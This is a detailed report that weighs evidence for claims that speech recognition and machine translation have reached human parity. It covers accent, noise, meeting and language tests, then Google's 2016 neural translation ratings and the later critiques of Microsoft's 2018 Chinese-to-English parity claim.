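The models made about 40% more errors on African American speakers than on speakers of General American. In 2020 the five companies' systems made over 80% more errors on Black speakers than on white speakers. Part of the reduction in the gap may come from the recordings, since people acting out a service call may speak more formally than people in an interview. Each accent also had only 10 to 16 speakers. The error rate for British speakers was nearly twice that for Australians, which is hard to explain by a shortage of British training data, so some of the differences probably reflect the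 particular people and calls.

Real conversations between patients and nurses were much harder to transcribe. *Decoding disparities*, a December 2024 study of home health care, compared four systems on the speech of Black and white patients. Amazon's general-purpose service was the most accurate, but its error rate averaged 59%, with a median of 39%. The median for Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, was 84%. Amazon's error rate was 86% on utterances of under five words, largely because the service credited words to the wrong speaker when the talk was fast or overlapped. These scores therefore include errors in telling speakers apart as well as errors in recognizing words.

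Speech recognition works well on clean recordings of non-native English. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, McGuire (2025) tested five systems on speakers with six first languages, including Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. The lowest average error was 5.4% on sentences read aloud and 6.3% on a story told freely. These are match error rates, which are never higher than word error rates because the denominator also counts inserted words. McGuire describes the result for read speech as approaching human accuracy, but he did not measure how well people understand these speakers, and his human figure of 5.8% comes from earlier studies of other recordings.

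### Background noise and invented text

In at least one controlled test, machines now transcribe noisy speech more accurately than ordinary listeners. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people transcribe English sentences mixed with noise that ranged from slightly louder than the voice to 10 decibels quieter. The listeners could pause and replay the audio. Their word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, was 85.6%. Parakeet, a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, reached 95.0%, and a large version of Whisper reached 94.1%. Without noise, the listeners scored 95.1% and the two models 97.0% and 98.1%, so noise reduced the listeners' accuracy far more than the models'.

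The same results help to date the change. An English-only version of Whisper Base, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2022, scored 85.9% in noise, level with the listeners. An earlier model, wav2vec2, scored 70.2%. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the newer models' advantage to large amounts of noisy training audio and to a built-in knowledge of language. However, the test was an easy version of the problem, because each recording had a single voice saying prepared sentences. The researchers also used only 30 sentences, and the listeners were not professional transcribers.

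*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports the opposite result. People still caught 80% of the key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while a recognition model had an error rate above 80% in heavy noise. The human figures come from nine volunteers and from earlier studies. The 2026 experiment is better evidence for a single voice in noise because it gave people and several named models the same recordings. *Moravec's Paradox* also found the machine's output largely unintelligible when voices overlapped, and larger studies agree that machines have trouble with overlapping voices.

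Newer models also make a new kind of error. The part of Whisper that writes out the text has learned which words tend to follow which, and when the sound is unclear it can produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke, or repeat a phrase over and over. In the worst case de Oliveira and colleagues recorded, word accuracy fell to −2061%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. They counted any score below zero as zero so that a few such failures would not dominate the averages. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it means Whisper's 94.1% understates how badly it can fail.

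In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented text in Whisper's transcripts of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. Inventions this rare hardly change an average error rate, but someone who reads a transcript without the recording cannot spot them.

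Error rates also depend on how a product prepares the audio. In the call-center test by Beck and colleagues, the third version of Whisper's large model had an error rate of 10.7% when people had marked the start and end of each utterance, and 42.9% when software cut the calls every 30 seconds. The same change raised the error rates of other developers' models by about three percentage points at most. Two companies that offer "Whisper transcription" could therefore deliver transcripts of very different quality.

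### Several speakers and distant microphones

A useful meeting transcript has to show who said what. Researchers often measure this with a stricter error rate, which counts a word as correct only if the system credits it to the right speaker and places it within five seconds of when it was said. The rate can exceed 100% because words the system wrongly adds count as errors, along with words it misses.

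The CHiME challenges, a series of research competitions, have tested speech recognition in difficult surroundings since 2011. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2023 and 2024 rounds, in which microphones stood around the room instead of close to each speaker. The best systems had an error rate of around 11% on short office meetings, but every system stayed above 30% on dinner parties that moved between rooms. Error rates for the dinner parties fell noticeably when the organizers supplied information about who was speaking and when, so much of the difficulty lay in working that out.

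Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, compared leading approaches on three kinds of recordings. The dinner parties in their test took place in one room:

| | Two-person interviews | Office meetings | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result with several microphones | 10.1% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Best result with one microphone | 14.7% | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, one microphone | 115.5% | 126.3% | 111.1% |

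Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, had particular trouble with timing. Gemini's error rate on office meetings fell to 39.1% when the scoring ignored when each word was said. The systems that did best on meetings and parties have separate components for identifying speakers and recognizing words.

Most of the remaining errors come from overlapping speech. The best office-meeting system had an error rate of 6.4% on utterances where one person spoke alone and 17.9% on those where voices overlapped. The first figure is close to the error rate of Microsoft's transcribers on Switchboard, even though the meeting microphones were across the room and the scoring was stricter. But people interrupt each other so often in these meetings that about three quarters of the words are in overlapping utterances. Switchboard did not have this problem because each speaker had a separate channel.

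Like Microsoft's 2016 system, many of the competition systems combine several models and run slowly. One entry designed for efficiency still took about two and a half times as long as the recording to process it. But a meeting transcript may be useful without being very accurate. When Cornell and colleagues had a language model summarize the office meetings, its summaries of transcripts with error rates above 50% were roughly as good as its summaries of the best transcripts.

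Accuracy falls as the number of speakers rises. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in October 2026 on 297 recordings of up to 30 minutes, in six languages other than English. The models credited 9.1% of speaking time to the wrong person with two speakers, and 25.6% with seven or more. People would also find a noisy dinner party difficult to transcribe, and none of these studies of meetings and parties scored human transcribers on the same audio, so they cannot show how far machines are from parity.

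### Age and ability

There is little evidence on how age affects recognition. Beck and colleagues recruited speakers aged 18 to 70, so the test included no children, and only 15% of the speakers were over 50. They published scores by accent but not by age, which means the results cannot be used to assess how the models handle older voices.

For severe speech impairments, comparing a model with "a person" makes little sense, because so much depends on whether the person knows the speaker. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a model adapted to one Czech speaker who has a breathing tube in his neck and a condition that weakens the muscles used in speech. Eight strangers transcribed 25 of his utterances with a character error rate, the same measure applied to letters instead of words, of 118%, which means they understood practically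 nothing. Four of his assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them, at 42%, was significantly more accurate than the model. That assistant had the advantage of knowing what he was likely to say and being used to following his voice without seeing his face. The model had to be built for one person and was still less accurate than a familiar listener, so it is not yet the general solution that Microsoft was looking for.

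### Languages other than English

Speech recognition now works well in some other widely spoken languages. The best average error rate on the Open ASR Leaderboard for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese was 2.67% in March 2026. Most of the test recordings are of people reading aloud, and all five languages have plenty of training data.

Arabic shows the problem more clearly, because its spoken dialects differ widely and have no standard spelling. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (Hussein, Watanabe and Ali, 2021) reports machine error rates of 12.5% on broadcasts, but 27.5% and 33.8% on two collections of dialect speech. Linguists and educated native speakers also transcribed three hours of new recordings for the study, and their error rate was on average 3.5 points lower than the machines'.

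Speech recognition now has at least some coverage of many more languages, and a Meta model on the leaderboard handles 1,676. Covering more languages seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, since this model's error rate on short English clips was 8.14%, compared with 5.42% for the leader, which covers 14 languages. The leaderboard has no tests in the smaller languages that such a model is meant to serve.

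Long conversations remain hard to transcribe, even in major languages. In the October 2026 test by Ge and colleagues, the lowest error rates for general-purpose models were between 23% and 35% in Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian. These rates include words credited to the wrong speaker but ignore timing. In Thai, every general-purpose model had an error rate of at least 99%. The researchers attribute this to speakers with similar voices, so the result may reveal little about how well the models recognize Thai. A specialized transcription model did better in most of the languages, but the researchers had used it to draft the reference transcripts, which experts then corrected, so its scores probably overstate its accuracy.

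### Cortana and the transcription services

In its 2016 announcement, Microsoft named three uses for the technology: the Xbox console, instant transcription for accessibility, and the assistant Cortana. Harry Shum, who headed the company's AI research group, said the technology would make "a truly intelligent assistant possible". Microsoft took Cortana off the Xbox in 2019, closed its phone apps in 2021 and ended the separate Windows app in 2023.

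Poor speech recognition was probably not the main reason for Cortana's decline. People tend to speak to machines in short, well-formed requests, which current systems transcribe almost perfectly. But an assistant also has to work out what the user wants and then do it, and Shum had said in the same announcement that it would be "much longer" before computers understood the real meaning of speech.

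Transcription fared better. The instant transcription promised in 2016 now exists, though the record-breaking system itself was unsuitable for live captions. In August 2017 Microsoft said that customers were already benefiting from its speech research through Presentation Translator, which added live translated subtitles to talks, and Cognitive Services, which sold speech recognition to software developers. It gave no accuracy figures for either. Microsoft added live captions to PowerPoint in 2019 and to Windows 11 in 2022, and it still sells speech recognition to developers under its Azure brand.

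### Each condition in December 2026

In this table, "reached" means that a publicly available system has matched people on a suitable test or, where no human comparison exists, that its error rate is low enough for ordinary use.

| Condition | Judgment | Time after October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls between strangers | Reached by 2022, compared with paid transcribers | About six years at most |
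| Background noise, one speaker | Reached with a model from September 2022, compared with untrained listeners | About six years |
| Several speakers and distant microphones, office meetings | Partly reached by 2024, with about 11% errors in the best research systems | About eight years |
| Several speakers and distant microphones, parties | Not reached, with 25% errors or more | Over ten years so far |
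| Accents and non-native English | Partly reached by April 2026; good on clear recordings, but uneven between accents | About nine and a half years |
| Children and older people | Not shown to be reached | Over ten years so far |
| Severe speech impairments | Not reached; a familiar listener still does better | Over ten years so far |
| Languages and dialects with little data | Not reached; many now have coverage, but evidence of human-level accuracy is lacking | Over ten years so far |

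## Google's neural translation launch of September 2016

On 27 September 2016, three weeks before Microsoft's speech announcement, Google announced that Google Translate now used a neural network to translate Chinese into English. Google Translate had roughly half a billion users, and anyone who read both languages could try the new system on their own text from the first day. The other three announcements concerned research systems and their test scores.

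### From phrases to whole sentences

Google Translate had relied for ten years on phrase-based translation, which broke a sentence into words and short phrases, looked them up in a table built from statistics, and then applied rules to fix the word endings and order. Because it translated the pieces largely independently, the output sometimes resembled "a shaken bag of fridge magnets", as The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) put it.

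The new system, Google Neural Machine Translation (GNMT), begins with an encoder, a network that reads the whole source sentence and turns each word or part of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. A second network, the decoder, then writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step it estimates how probable every possible next piece is, given the source sentence X and the pieces y₁, y₂ and so on that it has already written. The probability of a whole translation Y is the product of these steps:

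P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

An attention mechanism controls which parts of the source sentence influence each step. It gives every source vector a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the weighted sum to the decoder. If the system is translating the French phrase "la maison bleue" and has already written "the", the next word should be "blue", because English puts the adjective before the noun. A well-trained network might therefore give "bleue" a weight of 0.8, "maison" 0.15 and "la" 0.05.

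The decoder multiplies the probabilities of the words in a translation, so if it gives "the", "blue" and "house" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.68. Each additional word lowers the total, so a search for the most probable translation tends to favor short ones that leave something out. Wu and colleagues added a correction for length and a penalty for neglecting parts of the source sentence. Together these raised the BLEU score of one English-to-French model from 30.3 to 31.4, but the system still dropped words, one of the faults that Le and Schuster listed in the launch post.

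Rare words had been another weakness of neural translation. GNMT splits them into common fragments, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", and can write any word with a vocabulary of about 32,000 fragments. This matters most in languages whose words take many endings. The slides *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017) suggest that the fragments raised Russian-to-English translation from slightly below the old system to almost half a point above it on Google's 0-to-6 scale.

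### The side-by-side ratings

Google tested the system on translating Spanish, French and Chinese to and from English. For each of 500 Wikipedia and news sentences per direction, Wu and colleagues showed bilingual raters side-by-side translations by the old system, the new system and a person fluent in both languages. Scientific American reported that the test was blind.

The raters had written definitions for some of the scores. A 6 meant that the translation had exactly the meaning of the original and correct grammar. A 4 meant that it kept most of the meaning but might have some grammar mistakes, and a 2 that it kept some of the meaning but missed significant parts. These are the average scores, with the share of the gap that the new system closed:

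| Direction | Old system | New system | Human | Gap to human score closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
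| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

The new system scored between 0.30 and 0.57 points higher than the old one. These improvements are large by Google's standards, since Schuster gives 0.1 points as the threshold for a significant change worth launching. The New York Times reported that an early test in 2016 found an average gain of 0.4 points, roughly as much as the old system had gained in its entire history.

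A separate test on a public benchmark of English-to-French news sentences gave a similar result. The best available phrase-based system scored 3.87, Google's neural system 4.46 and the human translation 4.82. The neural system therefore closed 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translation.

Outside experts generally accepted the improvement. In Slator's *hyperbolic experts weigh in on google neural translate*, a survey of industry reactions, Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh was confident that the new system was substantially better than the old one. Kirti Vashee, a consultant who dismissed the announcement as marketing, still acknowledged "definite and clear progress". Joss Moorkens of Dublin City University said his group's tests on educational texts had found a marked preference for neural translations, though these were not necessarily quicker to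 correct.

Wu and colleagues published only the averages, without margins of error. If the scores for individual sentences have a standard deviation of 1 point, chance alone could easily shift the difference between two averages by about 0.1 points, though probably by less because all three translations were of the same sentences. The gains over the old system are much larger than that.

Human translators outscored Google's system by only 0.06 points from French to English and 0.08 from English to Spanish, so the test was probably too small to show which was better in those two directions. In the other four, the human translators led by 0.19 to 0.39 points, differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

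### What "reduces translation errors by 60%" means

The percentage is the share of the gap between the old system's score and the human score that the new system closed. Nobody in this experiment counted errors. For English to Spanish, the share is (5.428 − 4.885) / (5.504 − 4.885), or 0.543 / 0.619, which Wu and colleagues give as 87%. Measured against a perfect score of 6 instead of the human score, the same improvement is 0.543 / 1.115, or 49%. For Chinese to English, the two figures are 60% and 25%.

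There is a case for measuring against human translators, because raters seldom agree that a translation is perfect. A system may have no realistic chance of averaging 6, and the human score shows what good work receives in practice. But the word "errors" suggests that someone counted the mistakes and found 60% fewer. Dean, one of the paper's co-authors, described the result more accurately in his 2017 talk *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*: the system "closes gap between old system and human-quality translation by 58% to 87%".

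The percentage also depends heavily on the human score when the gap is small. If the human translators had averaged 0.05 points lower from French to English, the reported reduction would have been 96% instead of 83%, with no change in the system's output. If they had averaged 0.05 points higher, it would have been 73%. The same changes from Chinese to English would only have moved the figure between 57% and 64%. The two highest percentages in the table are therefore the least reliable.

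Google was inconsistent about the headline figure. The abstract gives an average reduction of 60%, which is lower than the 69% simple average of the six published percentages. The launch post gave a range of "more than 55%-85%".

Vashee accused Google of presenting improvements of 10% in BLEU as reductions of 55% to 85%. On the public benchmark, BLEU did rise by only 9%, from 37.0 to 40.35, while the raters' scores closed 62% of the gap to the human translation. Mike Schuster, one of the paper's lead authors, replied to Slator that BLEU and the raters' scores are different measures. He was right, and a given percentage rise in BLEU does not correspond to a fixed improvement in quality. Vashee's complaint is more persuasive as a warning that readers would not know what the percentages referred to.

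### Simple sentences and fallible raters

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their test sentences were simple and left difficult cases and longer texts to future work. A test of single sentences cannot show when a system translates a term two ways on one page, or picks the wrong pronoun because the person's name was in the previous sentence. In the launch post, Google admitted that GNMT translated sentences without considering the surrounding paragraph.

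The gap between the new system and human translators also varied with the text. From English to French, human translations scored 0.20 points higher than the system's on Google's own sentences but 0.36 points higher on the public benchmark, even though the benchmark system combined eight models. The benchmark's sentences may have been harder, and training data may also explain part of the difference, because Google had between 100 and 1,000 times as much for its production system as the benchmark provided.

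Wu and colleagues suggested that the human translations received imperfect scores because some sentences were ambiguous, raters applied the scale differently, and translators varied in skill. Scores are comparable only within a row of the table, where the raters judged translations of the same sentences. Human translations from Chinese to English averaged 4.636, less than the old phrase-based system scored in four of the other directions, but this doesn't mean that the old system translated French better than people translate Chinese.

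Raters also did not always understand the sentences well enough to judge them. Wu and colleagues give an example from the benchmark, in which the English sentence was "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". Presumably the woman was trapped. These are the three French versions:

- The old system's version contained a grammatical mistake and trapped the dog walker instead of the woman. It received a 6.
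- The new system's version had a dog sled, trapped in the quarry, spotting the woman. It received a 2.
- The human version used a feminine word for "trapped", which can refer to the woman. It received a 5.

Wu and colleagues disagreed with the 6 and printed the example to show what can go wrong with such scores. The mistake favored the old system, so it gives no reason to think that the raters exaggerated the improvement. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over 500 sentences. Raters who cannot tell an adequate translation from an excellent one are a more serious problem for the comparison with people, because they give both similar scores and make the machine look closer to the human than it is.

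In another published example, GNMT produced a fluent French translation that reversed the meaning of the English. The English sentence said that recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors, and the French said that the events had attracted them. Raters gave this translation a 2 and gave a 5 to the old system's clumsier version, which said the investors were worried. GNMT scored 6 on each of the other three examples. A system that is usually excellent but occasionally badly wrong can have the same average score as one that is always fairly good, and users who cannot read the source language have no way to spot the bad sentences.

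The human baseline was also modest. Wu and colleagues described the translators as fluent in both languages, without saying that they were professionals, and compared the system with "average bilingual human translators". The experiment therefore supports a claim of near-human quality only relative to ordinary bilingual translators, and only for simple sentences from two kinds of text. The support is clearest for English to Spanish and French to English. The evidence for a large improvement over the old system is much stronger, because the same raters scored both systems and the gain appeared in every translation direction.

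### The title, the paper and the launch post

The paper's subtitle, "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation", is not limited to particular languages or types of text. Moorkens told Slator that he would have preferred "Narrowing the Gap", which fits the results better. Sennrich objected that the subtitle "raises wrong expectations", because machine translation still fell short of human quality on most types of text. Google's experiment covered only encyclopedia articles and news, so its results could not refute his objection.

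The abstract is more carefully worded. It compares the new system with the old one, states that the sentences were isolated and simple, and does not claim that the translations are close to human quality.

Wu and colleagues wrote in their results section that human and machine translations were "nearly indistinguishable", but only in "some cases" and for their simple sentences. This phrase caused the most trouble because several early headlines left out those limits, which turned a reasonable statement into a claim of human parity.

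Slator asked Schuster whether it was hyperbole to write that the system "approaches" the accuracy of average bilingual translators. He replied that the full sentence, which limits the claim to some of the test sets, was accurate, and pointed to a chart for English to Spanish on which the human and machine scores had roughly similar distributions. Wu and colleagues call this "a typical language pair", but the new system closed more of the gap with human translators there than in any other direction. The human translators' lead was about five times as large from Chinese to English, the direction that Google launched, as from English to Spanish.

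Le and Schuster were the most cautious of all about human quality in their launch post. They called the translations "vastly improved" over the old system's but said machine translation was "by no means solved", listing mistranslated names and rare terms among the remaining faults. Microsoft, by contrast, made a broader claim in its October announcement than in the paper behind it.

Schuster later told The New York Times that the team had struggled with the wording in the final weeks. He had wanted to convey that "It's much better than it was before, but not as good as humans". That sentence fits the published averages in all six directions and would have been a better summary than the subtitle.

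### From one language to 97

Google had to make GNMT faster before launching it. In February 2016 the system took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. The Translate team added delays for a small share of users and found that they did not notice when translations took up to five times as long as usual, but did notice when they took eight times as long. Better algorithms and a new kind of Google chip, designed for fast but less precise arithmetic, cut the time to about 0.2 seconds. In early September Google gave the new system to 10% of its Chinese-to-English users without telling them.

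Because the service had to be fast, the published ratings are also more relevant to what users received. The scores for the six directions came from single models, whereas Microsoft's 2016 speech result combined the outputs of many models by voting. Wu and colleagues also left out the extra training that had raised BLEU without improving the raters' scores.

The test sentences were less representative. Google had found that many people enter what The New York Times called "weird little shards of language" rather than full sentences. In December 2017, Schuster still listed short, rare queries among the system's problems, giving the translation of "deoxyribonucleic acid" into Japanese as an example. The system had also turned "5 days ago" into "6 days ago" in Korean. It translated "The cat is a good computer" into Chinese as a fragment about English translation, and it began many sentences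 containing news with the word "Reuters". A sample of Wikipedia and news sentences would be a poor measure of how often users met such failures.

Google extended the system to 97 of its 103 languages in less than a year. The dates come from Schuster's slides:

| Date | Languages added for translation to and from English | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Chinese, into English only | 1 |
| November 2016 | French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, and English into Chinese | 8 |
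| March 2017 | Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese, Thai, Polish, Arabic and Hebrew | 15 |
| April 2017 | 26 more, including 16 European and eight Indian languages | 41 |
| June and August 2017 | 56 more | 97 |

The first eight languages accounted for more than 35% of all requests, according to Google's November 2016 announcement, *Found in translation*. Google also began selling other businesses access to the system that day. It said that Translate was improving "more in a single leap" than in the previous ten years combined, but Schuster later said this only of "some improvements". The gains were largest for translation into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, at 0.6 to 1.5 points.

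The published comparison with human translators covered only three of the 97 languages. Juan Alonso of the translation company Lucy Software had already warned in Slator's survey that Google had tested languages with large amounts of training data and relatively simple word forms. Many of the languages that followed had far less data. Turovsky, Google's product manager for Translate, explained in *Making the internet more inclusive in India* (2017) that the company trained related Indian languages together so that Marathi and Bengali could benefit from the larger supply of Hindi data. This may have been a sensible way to improve on the old system, but the 2016 ratings don't show how close the results came to human translation.

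Google did not present the later launches as human parity. When it added Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, *Higher quality neural translations for a bunch more languages* (Turovsky, 2017) described the translations as "still far from perfect". By June 2020 Google had replaced the 2016 model. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) still described the best systems as lagging "significantly behind human performance" in all but the most specific translation tasks.

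## Microsoft's Chinese-to-English news translation claim of March 2018

On 14 March 2018, Microsoft announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system to translate sentences of Chinese news articles into English "with the same quality and accuracy as a person". Google had not gone so far as to say that its system translated as well as people do.

By the end of August 2018, two groups of researchers had asked new raters to judge the same translations, and the raters preferred the human versions. A third group reached the same conclusion in 2019. All three used data that Microsoft had published so that others could check its claim. They objected to Microsoft's testing method but did not dispute that the system was very good.

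### Two definitions of parity

Hassan and colleagues acknowledged that earlier announcements of this kind had been too optimistic, and they offered two definitions:

1. A machine has reached human parity if a bilingual person judges a human translation to be equivalent in quality to the machine's.
2. A machine has reached human parity if its scores on a test set do not differ significantly from those of human translations.

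The first definition is close to the everyday meaning, but it rests on one person's opinion of one translation, and people disagree. The second applies a standard statistical test to scores for many sentences. Hassan and colleagues chose it as fairer and more principled. Besides their caveats about remaining errors and other kinds of text, they noted that parity holds only relative to the particular human translations used.

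The second definition is also easier to meet, because a weak test can miss a real difference. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) wrote in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence.

### Four training methods and a filter

Microsoft's system was a Transformer, a neural network that takes in all the words of a sentence at once instead of reading them in order. The researchers trained it on 18 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences and added four methods:

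- Dual learning trains a Chinese-to-English model and an English-to-Chinese model together. The first translates a Chinese sentence that has no human translation, and the second estimates how easily it could recover the original, which tells the first how well it did. For sentences that do have a human translation, a penalty pushes the two models towards consistent probabilities.
- Deliberation uses two decoders, the part of the network that writes the translation. The first writes a complete draft, and the second writes the final version with the whole draft in view. An ordinary decoder cannot take account of words that it has not yet written.
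- Joint training also uses a model for each direction. Each model translates ordinary text to create artificial sentence pairs for the other to train on. Better models make better pairs, so the researchers repeat the cycle until the results stop improving.
- Agreement regularization trains one model to write a sentence from the first word to the last and another to write it from the last word to the first. A mistake tends to spoil whatever the model writes next, so the two models are weakest at opposite ends of the sentence. Training penalizes them for disagreeing, which lets each learn from the other.

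A Transformer also trained on machine-translated sentence pairs had a BLEU score of 25.6. Adding dual learning and deliberation raised the score to 27.4, as did adding agreement regularization and joint training instead. The best single model, a larger network trained with 35 million extra sentence pairs, scored 27.7 without any of these four methods. The researchers had selected the extra pairs with a new filter that removes poor translations. Microsoft's announcement explained the four methods but did not mention the filter.

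The final system, Combo-6, picked the best candidate from nine models. Three used the extra data, three used dual learning and three used agreement regularization. Combo-6 scored 28.4, compared with 26.4 for Sogou's system.

### The evaluation

The test set, newstest2017, contains 2,001 sentences from news articles. It came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly translation contest. Hassan and colleagues compared their systems with a vendor's new translation, a human correction of Google Translate's output and the original WMT reference, which they knew to contain errors. The vendor's translators were told to translate from scratch, without online translation tools.

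The abstract also claims a significant lead over "crowd-sourced non-professional translations". The evaluation included no separate set of such translations, so the phrase seems to refer to the original WMT reference. But Microsoft's announcement described the same test set as professionally translated.

Each round used 15 bilingual crowd workers as raters. They scored accuracy from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment, and three raters scored each translation. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded raters who failed to notice them. The system's developers had no access to the new human translations.

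There were six rounds, three on one sample of sentences and one on each of three other samples. Each round produced at least 607 marks per system. For the headline result, Hassan and colleagues combined the three rounds on the first sample, which gave at least 1,827 marks per system:

| Group | Translation | Average mark | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft's Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 |
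| 1 | New human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | Microsoft's Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Microsoft's Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 |
| 2 | Human correction of Google Translate | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | Original WMT reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Microsoft Translator, October 2017 | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| 4 | Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 |

Translations in the same group did not differ significantly, and each group scored significantly higher than the groups below it. Combo-6 was in the same group as the new human translation, so it met the second definition.

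The six separate rounds were slightly less favorable to the machine, with the new human translation getting a higher z-score than Combo-6 in five of them. None of these leads was significant, so each round was a tie under Microsoft's rule. But the human translation also led by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points on the three other samples, which suggests a small human advantage that rounds of about 600 marks were too small to confirm.

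### Chinese text that had started as English

To save money, WMT's organizers commissioned English translations of Chinese articles and Chinese translations of English articles, then used the combined set to test translation in both directions. As a result, 1,000 of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in newstest2017 were translations from English.

One of these sentences was originally "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover", where DTLA means downtown Los Angeles. A translator put it into Chinese for WMT, and Microsoft's vendor and system each translated the Chinese back into English. The vendor wrote "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which is better English and keeps the word "loft".

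Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which researchers call translationese. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, four researchers from Groningen and Dublin measured this in newstest2017 by dividing the number of different words by the total. The ratio was 13% higher in the half originally written in Chinese than in the half translated from English. They suspected that the translated half favored the machine because it was simpler.

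The researchers gave five raters 49 documents containing 503 sentences. For each sentence, the raters ranked Microsoft's new human translation and the outputs of Combo-6 and Google Translate, and they could see the Chinese sentences before and after it. The rankings yielded 6,675 pairwise comparisons, which the researchers converted into scores with TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors by their wins and losses.

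On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Combo-6 scored 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally written in English, Combo-6 scored 1.06 and the human translation scored 0.77, but the difference was not significant. Google Translate scored lowest on both, with −3.14 and −1.83.

The same pattern was already present in Microsoft's own data. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the marks behind the headline result by the original language of the sentence:

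| Original language | New human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 70.0 | 73.8 |

The machine gained 9.5 points on the sentences originally written in English, and the human translation only 2.9. The headline tie therefore averaged a human lead on the half originally written in Chinese and a machine lead on the half originally written in English. The human lead was not significant in this sample. But *Attaining the Unattainable?* analyzed all of Microsoft's published marks together, allowing for sentence length and for differences between raters and between sentences, and found the human translation significantly better on text originally written in Chinese.

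Later work found that translated source text generally raises machine translation scores. According to *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, an earlier version of the 2020 paper, 93% of the 30 Chinese-to-English systems in two years of WMT contests scored higher on such text, by 3.6 points on average. In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral found inflated scores across test sets for 17 translation directions, and in some cases a different ranking of the systems. The two halves of a test set contain different articles, so topic may explain some of the gap in any one set, but it is less likely to explain a gap that appears in so many languages.

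The most damaging objection to Microsoft's claim is that its own raters scored human translators higher on text originally written in Chinese, which is mostly what people who use a Chinese-to-English translator want to read.

### Professional translators and other raters

Two of the five raters in *Attaining the Unattainable?* were professional translators. The other three were language technology researchers who spoke Chinese as their first language and had advanced English. For text originally written in Chinese, the professionals saw a large gap between the human translation (2.25) and Combo-6 (1.20). The non-professionals saw a smaller gap (1.32 and 0.94) that was not significant.

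The professionals also agreed with each other more often. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is how often two raters agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on half of the items and would agree on a third by chance, κ is 0.17/0.67, or about 0.25. The professionals had a κ of 0.254, and the others had a κ of 0.130. Both values are low, which is common when people compare good translations.

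The researchers concluded that non-professionals overlook subtle errors and are too lenient with machines. But they compared two professionals with three non-professionals, so the difference may come from the individual raters. Results from other studies are mixed. Professional translators in the study by Läubli and colleagues rated single sentences and found no significant difference in accuracy between Combo-6 and the human translators, while online workers in the larger test by Graham and colleagues preferred the human version. The choice of raters probably affected Microsoft's result less than the use of source text that was itself a translation.

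### Single sentences and whole documents

Combo-6 translated each sentence without seeing the rest of the article. Microsoft's raters also scored sentences in isolation and in random order. Human translators read the whole article and make its sentences fit together, but raters who see one sentence at a time cannot credit them for this.

Läubli and colleagues tested how much this mattered. They recruited professional translators with at least three years' experience and used only articles written in Chinese. The raters chose between the new human translation and Combo-6, or called a tie, first for accuracy and then for fluency. Different people judged the two qualities. Four translators compared the accuracy of the English with the Chinese source, and four native English speakers judged how good the English was without seeing the source. Each rater judged some isolated sentences and 50 whole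 documents:

| What the raters judged | Preferred Combo-6 | Tie | Preferred the human version | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | No |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | Yes |
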